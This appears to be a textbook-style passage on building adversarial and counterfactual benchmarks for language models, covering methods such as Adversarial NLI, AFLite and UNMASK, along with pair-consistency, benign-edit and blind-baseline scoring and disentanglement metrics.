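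One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's statement was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

Whenever a writer fooled the model, Nie and colleagues had two other people answer the same question. They kept the case if both agreed with the writer, asked a third person if not, and discarded the case if the disagreement remained. After each round they trained a new model on the collected cases, and the writers tried to fool the new model in the next round. The target in rounds two and three was RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT.

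| Round | Model attacked | Share of cases where the model's answer differed from the writer's | Share of cases where other people confirmed the model's error | Average tries per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, several copies | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, several copies | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

Finding examples that the model got wrong became harder with each round. The slight rise in the confirmed error rate in round three comes from new kinds of passage, such as fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell again, to 6.9%.

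The method yields new cases with checked answers, along with each writer's guess about why the model failed. The writer of the goose case thought the word "believed" had made the statement sound uncertain. That guess remains untested until someone tries the same statement without the word.

### Filtering out the easy cases

AFLite, a filtering algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a dataset of pronoun puzzles, needs no writers. It works as follows:

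1. Train the chosen model, called the adversary, on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. For the pronoun puzzles, this took 6,000 of 53,000 examples.
2. Use the adversary to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers that summarises the text (an embedding).
3. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the embeddings in one part and have it predict the answers in the other.
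4. For each example, calculate the share of these predictions that were right, and remove the examples with the highest shares above a set threshold.
5. Repeat until a round removes only a few examples.

If 45 out of 50 simple classifiers get an example right without having trained on it, the answer is easy to predict from the adversary's embedding. The algorithm takes little compute because the large model trains only once. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) adds that the algorithm can remove examples with biases nobody had identified, whereas earlier methods for natural language inference dealt only with known biases.

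AFLite removes easy examples, whether they are easy because they contain a shortcut or because they are plain instances of the intended skill. It also creates no new cases and does not show why a model fails, so the builder gets only a harder subset of the old dataset.

### Proposing a shortcut and testing it

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates turning a guess about a model into a test. Ravuru and Srivastava tried the method on two old models, BERT and RoBERTa, so they could check the results against the shortcuts that earlier work had documented.

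First, GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI examples without their answers, proposes surface patterns, and writes a line of code to detect each one. It proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the program keeps patterns that correlate with a particular answer in one part of the data and again in a second part. Ravuru and Srivastava took the ten highest-scoring patterns.

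A pattern can predict the answer in the data without the model using it, so the next step screens each pattern against the model's behaviour. Since none of the patterns predicts the answer perfectly, the training data already contain some mismatched cases. For negation, these are pairs in which the second sentence contains a word like "not" but does not contradict the first. The program compares two rates:

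- how often the model gives the associated answer when the pattern is present and that answer is wrong
- how often it gives that answer in control cases without the pattern

A pattern passes if the first rate is significantly higher. All ten passed on both models.

A pattern can pass without causing the errors, because sentences with negation may also differ from other sentences in other ways. The last step therefore removes the pattern without changing the correct answer. GPT-4o rewrites a pair of sentences, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another company, checks that the correct answer is still the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The program then measures how much the edit changes the tested model's probability for the answer associated with the pattern. It confirms the pattern if this probability falls by more than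 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

This step confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and it confirmed the same ones with all three random seeds. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the associated answer with and without the pattern, so a higher ratio means a stronger association in the data.

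| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Edited pairs tested | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | It follows | 3.49 | 106 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | It contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | yes | yes |
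| "There", "is" or a similar word in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | It contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | yes | no |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" in one and "none" in the other | It contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | It contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | no | no |

The pattern with the strongest association in the data is the only one that failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong association. The principle is right, but this pattern is a weak example. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing some confirmed patterns did, and the test failed because only 27 pairs were available. They calculate that a test with so few pairs would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time.

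Errors in the edits could also produce false confirmations. A reviewer who checked 50 edited MNLI pairs found five in which the correct answer had shifted, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". A model that handles such a pair correctly should assign a lower probability to contradiction. If one edit in ten changed the answer completely and that probability fell by 70 points each time, the average would fall by 7 points even if the model used no shortcut, about as much as it did for several of the contradiction patterns. The real distortion is probably smaller, since the reviewer considered all five cases borderline. RoBERTa's predictions on the same edited pairs also barely changed for three of the patterns, which would be odd if the edits had often changed the answer.

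As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the method on film reviews, where words such as "brilliant" go with favourable verdicts because they express approval. They confirmed none of the 13 patterns the method could test. This shows that BERT doesn't depend on any one group of such words, but it may still depend on words of praise in general, because an edited review has to remain favourable and so still contains other words of praise.

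The method can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it can't detect a topic or a writing style. When a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's contribution.

### Starting from a behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, search for the causes of a model's surprising behaviours. They give a language model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collecting 30 new responses each time. A third model counts how often the behaviour occurs, using a yes/no question fixed before the first edit.

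In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, or made an equivalent error, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was evidently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

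Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into test questions. Each question claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between to allow for sampling error, since the difference between two rates, each based on 30 responses, can have a standard error of up to 13 points. Even the false claims are plausible, because the investigator chose to test each of those edits.

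Filters also remove claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that a second agent could not reproduce from a description of the edit. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims. Every correct answer comes from running the edit, not from the investigator's written explanation, so a poor investigator may find dull behaviours but cannot mislabel a measured effect.

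These questions were first used to test three tools for interpreting a model's internal activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether each claim was true, with or without one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's output identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims.

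### Wrong label, ambiguous question or missing skill

When a model's answer to a case is marked wrong, the recorded answer may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the model may lack the skill to answer it. Until these explanations are ruled out, the case is not evidence that the model has failed to identify the intended rule.

Selecting the questions a model appears to fail raises the proportion whose recorded answers are wrong. Suppose 2% of the recorded answers to 1,000 yes/no questions are wrong, and a model answers 90% of the questions correctly. It contradicts the recorded answer on about 18 of the 20 mislabelled questions and 98 of the other 980, so mislabelling explains about 16% of its apparent failures. This share rises as the model improves. If the model is right 98% of the time, the mislabelled and correctly labelled questions each contribute about 20 apparent failures,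 so mislabelling explains half of them.

In *Adversarial NLI*, other people checked the model's apparent errors. They failed to confirm 38% of them in the first round and about half in the second and third rounds, which used stronger models.

Ambiguity is harder to remove by checking, because careful people may disagree for good reasons. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several datasets for this kind of task.

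A builder can separate the possible explanations with the following checks.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded answer is wrong | Several people answer without seeing the recorded answer or the model's | They agree with one another and reject the recorded answer |
| The question is ambiguous | Many more people answer | Their answers remain split |
| The model lacks the skill | Edit out the suspected shortcut without changing the answer or making the question easier | The model still fails |
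| The model relies on the shortcut | The same edit | The model now succeeds |

Renaming the parameters of randomNum did not change the difficulty of the arithmetic, so difficulty alone cannot explain Gemma's error. We have only the first check for the goose case. A failure after the edit is less conclusive than a success, because the builder may have suspected the wrong shortcut.

Confirming that a model uses a shortcut does not establish whether the training data left the choice of rule open or contradicted the rule the model learned. Distinguishing these cases requires retraining the model or comparing it with a rival model.

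### Are such sets fair to the models they rank?

Researchers often use adversarial sets to compare models, including models that were not used to build them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects the comparison. They filtered four datasets with a version of AFLite, using each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary, and scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

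Stronger adversaries produced sets that were harder for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The adversary's own performance fell the most. When Phang and colleagues ranked each model on the set it had filtered, almost every model placed several ranks lower than on the full dataset, and none placed higher. The scored copy and the filtering copy had been trained separately, so the weaknesses they shared came from their common pretraining.

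The other models' ranks also changed with the choice of adversary. Part of this is noise, because when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places. But filtering with a stronger adversary also left cases on which the original annotators had agreed less. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these cases were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

*Adversarial NLI* shows the same penalty. The RoBERTa models that the writers tried to fool in round three scored 20.4% on that round's test set, well below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT, trained on nearly the same data, scored 33.4%, even though RoBERTa beat it by almost 5 points on the ordinary MNLI test.

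Suppose models A and B both answer 90% of questions correctly, and B misses half of the questions that A misses. On a benchmark made up only of the questions A misses, A scores zero and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate overall. Model C answers only 80% of all questions correctly, but its errors are independent of A's, so it scores 80% on this benchmark and ranks first.

Bowman and Dahl object that a researcher can climb the ranking on an adversarial set by building a model that makes different errors from the adversary's, without making fewer. They add that selecting only the adversary's failures removes examples it already handles correctly, so the test no longer covers all the skills the task requires. In their view, such sets guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities that a benchmark should measure. They would prefer larger, carefully checked ordinary benchmarks, supplemented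 by competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each of several systems.

The builders reply that ordinary benchmarks stop being informative too soon. Nie and colleagues point out that models quickly reached top scores on GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, while people with no special training could still fool them. They also argue that the writers found weaknesses of a whole class of models. The results partly support this, since XLNet, a different kind of model that the writers never attacked, scored only 55.1% over the three rounds even after training on the data. The same training raised BERT's score from 19.8% to 50.5% and lowered its MNLI score by about a point. However, some of the gain may come from learning the writers' habits, since BERT scored 46.3% on cases by writers whose work appeared only in the test set.

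Bowman and Dahl have the better argument about ranking models. Their point about coverage matters less to someone building a benchmark to find out which rule a model has learned, because a held-out test already measures the skills that the adversarial set leaves out. The builder needs failures that reveal the rule, and can report them without treating the score as a measure of overall ability.

Several designs reduce the bias. The simplest is to leave the adversary, and any model built on the same pretraining, out of the ranking. *Adversarial NLI* used several copies of RoBERTa trained from different seeds, which stops writers from exploiting the quirks of one copy but leaves the weaknesses that all of them share. Phang and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of model, though they warn that this takes more resources and would still select contentious cases. For *JMedEthicBench*,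 Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models write questions that a medical chatbot should refuse and five others screen them. They kept both scoring models out of the main evaluation, and they take the success of their test strategies across 22 models as a sign that the weaknesses are general. A benchmark builder can also make one test set against each model and average the scores, so that every model is the adversary once. Another option is to search for cases on which two models disagree, which treats both alike from the start.

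### Benchmarks written by language models

When a language model writes a test and nobody selects for its failures, the test tends to favor that model. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had language models write texts for a translation test and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first, even when the other models agreed on a different order. Writing the texts and grading the translations each contributed to this advantage, which was larger when a model did both.

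Telling the models to write varied texts did not solve the problem, because each still wrote in a recognisable style that was easy for it to translate. Making the source texts measurably more diverse reduced the advantage but did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) also finds that this self-bias has several causes, not only a judge's preference for its own writing. Some models did worse than expected on model-written benchmarks in general.

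A benchmark that a model writes and then filters for its own failures could therefore have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. It is safer to base the answers on something other than the writing model's judgement. Ravuru and Srivastava use code to check that a pattern is gone and a model from a different family to check the meaning, and Karvonen and colleagues measure each edit's effect directly. Neither method guarantees representative cases, because a language model still selects which patterns or behaviours to investigate.

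### How adversarial sets age

Benchmarks tend to become less able to separate models over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that the leading models' scores were closer together on older and more frequently cited ones. Scores were further apart on benchmarks with larger test sets, which fits Bowman and Dahl's call for more test cases. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many cases as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

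An adversarial set can become outdated faster, because part of its difficulty is specific to the model it was built against. BERT scored 0% on the first round of *Adversarial NLI* because the test set contained only examples it had got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same two ordinary datasets and none of the new cases, scored 47.6%. On MNLI, switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised accuracy by only about 4 points. Most of the apparent progress on the adversarial set therefore came from replacing the model whose errors were used to build it.

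Individual shortcuts also go out of date. Three of the nine patterns confirmed for BERT had no clear effect on RoBERTa, so RoBERTa would pass a benchmark built around those three while still relying on word overlap. As models improve, mislabelled and ambiguous cases also make up a growing share of the remaining failures on an old test set.

Nie and colleagues propose running new rounds indefinitely so that the test stays hard. However, a score of 50% in one round isn't comparable to 50% in the next. To track progress over time, the builder can also test every new model on the earlier sets and a fixed held-out set, and record which model each set was built against.

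With automated methods, the builder can rerun the search itself on each new model. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one evaluation run at about $3,300 in Claude fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. From the same 4,714 prompts, the search produced 1,497 usable claims about the small model Qwen3-8B but only 1,076 about the much larger and more capable Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model may have fewer such weaknesses, or its remaining ones may be harder for the investigator to pin down with a single edit.

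## Scoring the results against the right baselines

A benchmark score means little without knowing how a system that lacks the tested ability would score. That system might be an equally accurate model whose errors are random, a model that changes its answer after any rewording, or one that ignores the input.

### Why pair consistency needs a comparison

Pair consistency depends on how many errors a model makes and how they are spread across pairs. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs and gets 20 of the 200 answers wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. If each error is in a different pair, the model fails 20 pairs and its consistency is 80%. If the errors come two to a pair, it fails 10 pairs and its consistency is 90%.

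Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, introduce relative consistency to put such a figure in context. Take every way of distributing the same number of right answers over the cases, and treat them all as equally likely. Relative consistency is the share of these arrangements in which pair consistency is no higher than the model's. With n pairs and a right answers, the number of arrangements with exactly c fully correct pairs is

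C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c)

Here C(n, c) counts the sets of fully correct pairs, C(n − c, a − 2c) counts the sets of half-correct pairs, and the power of two counts the ways to choose the right answer within each half-correct pair. Dividing by C(2n, a), the total number of arrangements, gives a probability. The results for 100 pairs and 180 right answers are as follows.

| Pair consistency | Pairs with two errors | Probability if errors fall at random | Relative consistency |
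|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| 81% | 1 | 40.9% | 75.7% |
| 82% | 2 | 19.1% | 94.7% |
| 83% | 3 | 4.6% | 99.3% |
| 84–90% | 4–10 | 0.7% | over 99.9% |

Consistency could reach 90%, but it almost never exceeds 83% when errors are random. If a model scored 86%, its errors would fall in the same pairs far more often than expected by chance.

A model can improve on both accuracy and consistency while its relative consistency falls. In an example from Johnson and Marasović, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency on 100 pairs has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of only 37.1%. The second model is the better one to use, but most random arrangements of its right answers would get both items right in more pairs than it did.

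They also recalculated some of Gardner and colleagues' results. The grammar parser and the ROPES model had almost the same pair consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but the parser's relative consistency was close to zero, while the ROPES model's was 97.8%. The parser's errors fell in different pairs much more often than expected by chance, which is consistent with its apparent bias towards one attachment.

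A high relative consistency is harder to interpret. The model for MC-TACO, a dataset about the timing of events, had a relative consistency of 95.2% although it got only 8.0% of the pairs right. It may have got those few pairs right for the right reasons, or they may have been the easy ones.

### Errors on original and edited cases

Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their calculation treats all cases as equally difficult. If some passages are hard in both versions, errors cluster in the same pairs and relative consistency rises. If the edited cases are harder than the originals, errors collect on the edited side of the pairs and relative consistency falls, even if the model isn't using a shortcut.

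The independence baseline allows for harder edits by using the two accuracies separately. If errors on the original and edited cases are independent, then

expected pair consistency = (accuracy on originals) × (accuracy on edits)

The parser's baseline is 0.647 × 0.460 = 29.8%, or about 45 of the 150 pairs, but the parser got only 26 right. Harder edits therefore cannot explain the shortfall.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) applied the same baseline to four current language models. On film reviews that crowd workers had edited to reverse the verdict, DeepSeek Flash classified 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edits correctly. The product of these accuracies gives a baseline of 87.9%, and the model got both reviews right in 87.7% of pairs. For all four models, on both these reviews and a set of hate-speech pairs, pair accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points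 of the baseline. Wang and Song conclude that pair accuracy provides mostly the same information as the two separate accuracies.

Accuracies as high as 95.5% and 92.0% restrict pair consistency to between 0.875 (if no pair has two errors) and 0.920 (if every misread original is also misread after the edit). DeepSeek's figure rules out strong clustering of errors within pairs, but a shortcut that spread errors over different pairs could lower it by only 0.004. The parser made enough errors for the comparison to be informative.

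### A gap that appeared when only the group changed

A pair score averages over many kinds of case, so it can also hide errors that affect only one kind. Wang and Song looked for such errors with HateCheck, a 2021 suite of 3,728 short English test sentences, each labelled hateful or non-hateful. It includes 421 templates, each with seven versions that differ only in the group they name: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not, regardless of the group named.

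For each group, the researchers calculated an excess miss rate on the hateful templates. For women, it is

the average over templates of (1 if the model misses the version about women, otherwise 0) − (the share of the other six versions that it misses)

If a model got the version about women wrong in 10 of 100 templates and got every other version right, the excess would be 10 percentage points. The rest of each template is the same for every group, so the gap cannot come from a different mix of sentences.

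In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on non-hateful sentences. The second-to-last column counts the templates in which the model missed the version about women but caught others, and the last column counts those in which its stated reasons also conflicted.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) | Templates missed for women | With conflicting reasons |
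|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 30 | 22 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 16 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 2 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal the gap: DeepSeek scored highest but had the second-largest gap. The film reviews didn't reveal it either, since Hy4's pair accuracy on them was within 0.001 of its baseline. HateCheck reported a similar weakness in BERT-based classifiers in 2021.

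Each model also gave a short reason for its answer. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech based on gender identity. A program searched the reasons for set phrases and counted a conflict when a model denied the attack on women or treated it as personal, but cited protected status for another group. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer, but a conflict does show that the model did not apply one stated definition to all the groups.

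Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither fall was statistically significant. Wang and Song say the definition left the gap unchanged. The gap remained, but the definition may have narrowed it a good deal for DeepSeek, where the interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5. The definition does not mention immigration status, and it clearly made Hy4 worse on immigrants, raising excess misses for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

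The same comparison can also show that an apparent bias comes from the benchmark. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the gap was only 3.6 points, and its interval (0.2 to 7.8) barely excluded zero. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged sentences contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The classifier still has a fault, but it involves reclaimed slurs rather than every mention of the group.

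Errors that all the models share should be checked separately. All four models were wrong on 26 HateCheck sentences, when independent errors would have produced about three. Of these sentences, 24 abused an individual or attacked a group outside the protected list. HateCheck labels such sentences non-hateful, but the models called them hateful. The models' labels evidently reflect a different definition of hate speech from the benchmark's, and the builder has to decide which definition the test should use. On the film reviews, all four models rejected the recorded answer for 170 texts. Nearly half of these were negative reviews rewritten as positive, and the models often cited leftover criticism or sarcasm.

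These results come from testing four models from Chinese companies on short artificial sentences, using one prompt that varied only in whether it included the definition. They don't show how often such misses occur on a real platform.

### What error correlation adds

The within-pair error correlation, φ, shows whether errors on the two members of a pair tend to occur together. With a₁ and a₂ as the accuracies on the originals and the edits,

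φ = (pair consistency − a₁a₂) / √(a₁(1 − a₁) · a₂(1 − a₂))

φ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the model always gets both members of a pair right or both wrong. Suppose a model misses 2% of hateful sentences and 2% of their respelled versions, and half of the missed originals are also missed when respelled. Pair consistency is then 97.0%, against a baseline of 96.04%. The difference is only about one point, but φ is 0.49 because its denominator is small when errors are rare.

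Hy4 shows the same pattern on HateCheck's label-preserving pairs, many of which consist of a sentence and a respelled version of it. Its pair accuracy was only 0.007 above the baseline, but φ was 0.55, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.72. Hy4 tended to miss hostile sentences about women however they were spelled, so these errors would probably recur on similar sentences.

A shortcut's effect on φ depends on the kind of edit. On label-preserving pairs, a shortcut that gets the original wrong usually gets the edited version wrong too, which makes φ positive. On label-changing pairs, a model that ignores the edit gets exactly one member of each pair right, which makes φ negative. The parser's results give φ ≈ −0.52. Pooling the two kinds of pair could cancel these effects, so the builder should calculate φ separately for each kind. When a model is highly accurate, φ cannot fall far below zero.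 In the example with 20 errors, φ cannot fall below −0.11 if the errors are divided equally between originals and edits.

### Comparing a targeted edit with a benign one

When a model's answer changes after an edit, the cause may be the feature the builder meant to change or just the new wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing each targeted edit with a benign edit of the same text.

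One study used 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding any in which gender matters to the diagnosis. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, and rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%. The first figure alone would suggest substantial gender bias, but the difference between the two is about seven patients out of 919 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

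Some models may still have a gender bias. A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after paraphrasing, a significant difference (p = 0.04). The larger model is less sensitive to wording in general, which makes a small effect of gender easier to detect.

The benign edit has to change about as much text as the targeted one. As Yang and colleagues increased the share of words and word fragments they paraphrased in a set of patient descriptions from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore told a language model to keep rewriting until the paraphrase matched the length of the targeted edit.

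The test compares both edits on the same original. For description i, let

Δᵢ = (change in output after the targeted edit) − (change in output after the benign edit)

If the targeted feature has no effect beyond rewording, the mean of Δ should be zero or less. With n descriptions and a standard deviation of s among the differences, the test statistic is

t = (mean of Δ) / (s / √n)

A large positive t is evidence of a specific effect. Pairing keeps borderline descriptions, whose answers change after almost any edit, from obscuring the comparison. The appropriate test for flip rates, the shares of answers that change, is a bootstrap instead. The program draws n descriptions at random with replacement, calculates both flip rates on that draw, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the targeted edit does not have the higher rate.

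### Why probabilities detect more than flips

A flip rate registers a change only when the model's preferred answer changes. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, nothing flips, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full flip. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities directly. Let P and Q be the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M their average. Then

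JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum over answers of P · log₂(P/M). JSD is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two distributions have no answer in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives 0.021, and the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 gives 0.0003. When Yang and colleagues simulated moderate effects of known size, JSD detected them reliably, while flip rates did so barely more often than the 5% expected from false alarms.

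One reanalysis applied both kinds of measure to MedPerturb, a medical dataset whose creators had reported that changes of gender and style affect models more than human experts. It ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions about what the patient should do, five measures and two models. After a correction for multiple testing, only five were significant. All five concerned the smaller model's response to more colourful language, and none concerned gender.

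The five positive results may be slightly inflated, because the colourful versions often changed so much text that no paraphrase could match them. Paraphrases almost always matched the gender edits, but with only 100 patient descriptions, the tests could still miss a modest effect. Paraphrases may also shift the meaning a little, which makes it harder to show that a targeted edit has a larger effect. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the gender effects as indistinguishable from those of paraphrasing, and do not claim that they are absent.

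To check that the method was not too strict, they swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 points more than after a paraphrase. The method also found a real bias in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Here the researchers expected an effect in a particular direction, so they fitted

change in log-odds of "professor" = β · d + error

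where d is +1 when the edit makes the person female and −1 when it makes the person male. For the model Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.49, so making the person female cut the odds of "professor" by nearly 40%. Yet the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually too certain for such a shift to matter. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer showed a significant effect for Qwen3-8B (p = 0.09), while JSD still did (p = 0.00002).

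A builder who can see only a model's text cannot compare probabilities and must rely on flips or on many repeated answers. In the hate-speech study, the other six versions of each template serve much the same purpose as a benign edit. Replacing one group's name with another always changes the wording slightly, so sensitivity to wording alone would not produce an effect specific to women.

### The score of a system that never looks

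The blind baseline depends on how the benchmark pairs its cases. If a set of yes/no pairs has equal numbers of each answer, a system that always says yes gets 50% accuracy. Its pair consistency, the share of pairs with both answers correct, is 50% on label-preserving pairs and zero on label-changing ones. Random guessing gives a consistency of 25% on either kind. A consistency of 45% would therefore be well above what a blind system could get on label-changing pairs, but below what it could get on label-preserving ones.

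Khanbayov and colleagues calculated a blind baseline for their videos of a droplet falling past a ruler. The model had to report the droplet's speed and the spacing between the ruler's marks in millimetres. The true spacing was about 1.59 mm, and relabelled versions halved it to 0.79 mm or doubled it to 3.18 mm. The original and the two relabelled versions each made up a third of the cases, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the stated spacing.

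No single number is within 10% of two of these values. A system that ignores the ruler can't vary its answer with the version, so any number it gives is right for at most one version. Its expected score is at most 1/3, and choosing numbers at random does not help. In general, the best expected score for such a system is the share of cases that belong to the most common version, provided that the correct answers are too far apart for one number to be right for two versions and nothing else in the input reveals the version. If the builder scored only the two relabelled versions, the bound would rise to 1/2.

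All three vision-language models scored far below 1/3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 0 of 243 answers right, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 1 of 240, and Qwen3-VL-30B got 0 of 243. Nearly all their answers were 0.5 mm or 1 mm, whatever the ruler showed. When the researchers told the same models to ignore the video and always report the original spacing, each scored exactly 1/3.

A model can thus score higher by ignoring the video than by answering freely, depending on which number it defaults to. The researchers at first thought the ruler's marks were 1 mm apart. If they had kept that mistaken value as the correct answer, Gemini and Qwen3-VL would have scored about 1/3 with the same replies. Only a score clearly above the baseline is evidence that a model reads the ruler. If all 243 answers were independent, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting above-baseline performance only if the model's true success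 rate was at least 41%. But the answers came from 27 clips, so they may not be independent, and the required rate could be as high as 51%.

Another way to estimate a blind score is to remove the input and retest a model. This shows how well that one model guesses, whereas the calculated bound applies to every blind system and requires no model runs.

### Metrics for recovered hidden factors

Some benchmarks score a model's internal numbers instead of its answers. The builder simulates data from known hidden factors, such as the temperature and current in a circuit, and a network converts each observation into a list of numbers, called codes. A metric measures how well the codes recover the factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual metrics can give high scores to codes that have not recovered the factors and low scores to codes that have.

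The most common metric is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), used in 25 of the 62 papers reviewed. It matches each factor with a different code so that the correlations are as strong as possible, then averages their absolute values. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that each code tracks one factor.

Suppose temperature T and current I both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. A network produces two codes that mix them:

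u = 3T + 2I

v = 2T + 3I

MCC matches u with T and v with I. Both correlations equal

(3 + 2ρ) / √(13 + 12ρ)

If the factors are independent, MCC is 0.83. If a thermostat links them so that ρ = 0.9, MCC rises to 0.98, even though the codes mix the factors exactly as before. The code u would then give good temperature readings until someone changed the current without changing the temperature. As with a shortcut, the data contain too few cases in which one factor changes without the other.

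Another metric, R², measures how well a linear combination of the codes predicts each factor. It equals 1 for these codes whatever the correlation, because T = (3u − 2v)/5 and I = (3v − 2u)/5. The metric has to match the equivalence class in the claim, so R² is suitable for testing whether the codes preserve the factors up to linear mixing, but not whether each code tracks a single factor.

A third metric, DCI-D, trains a predictor for each factor and checks whether each code helps predict only one factor. The table gives examples of how all three metrics can mislead.

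| Metric | False success | False failure |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | The codes mix correlated factors, or recover one factor out of ten and omit the rest | Several codes together store one factor |
| R² | The codes mix the factors, but the claim is one factor per code | The codes store the factors in a strongly nonlinear form |
| DCI-D | The codes mix the factors, and there are many more codes than factors | Each code tracks one factor, but one factor determines another |

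MCC can falsely indicate failure when a model stores an angle, spread evenly around a circle, as its sine and cosine. The two codes together determine the angle exactly, but MCC can use only one code per factor, and the angle's correlation with its sine is only 0.78.

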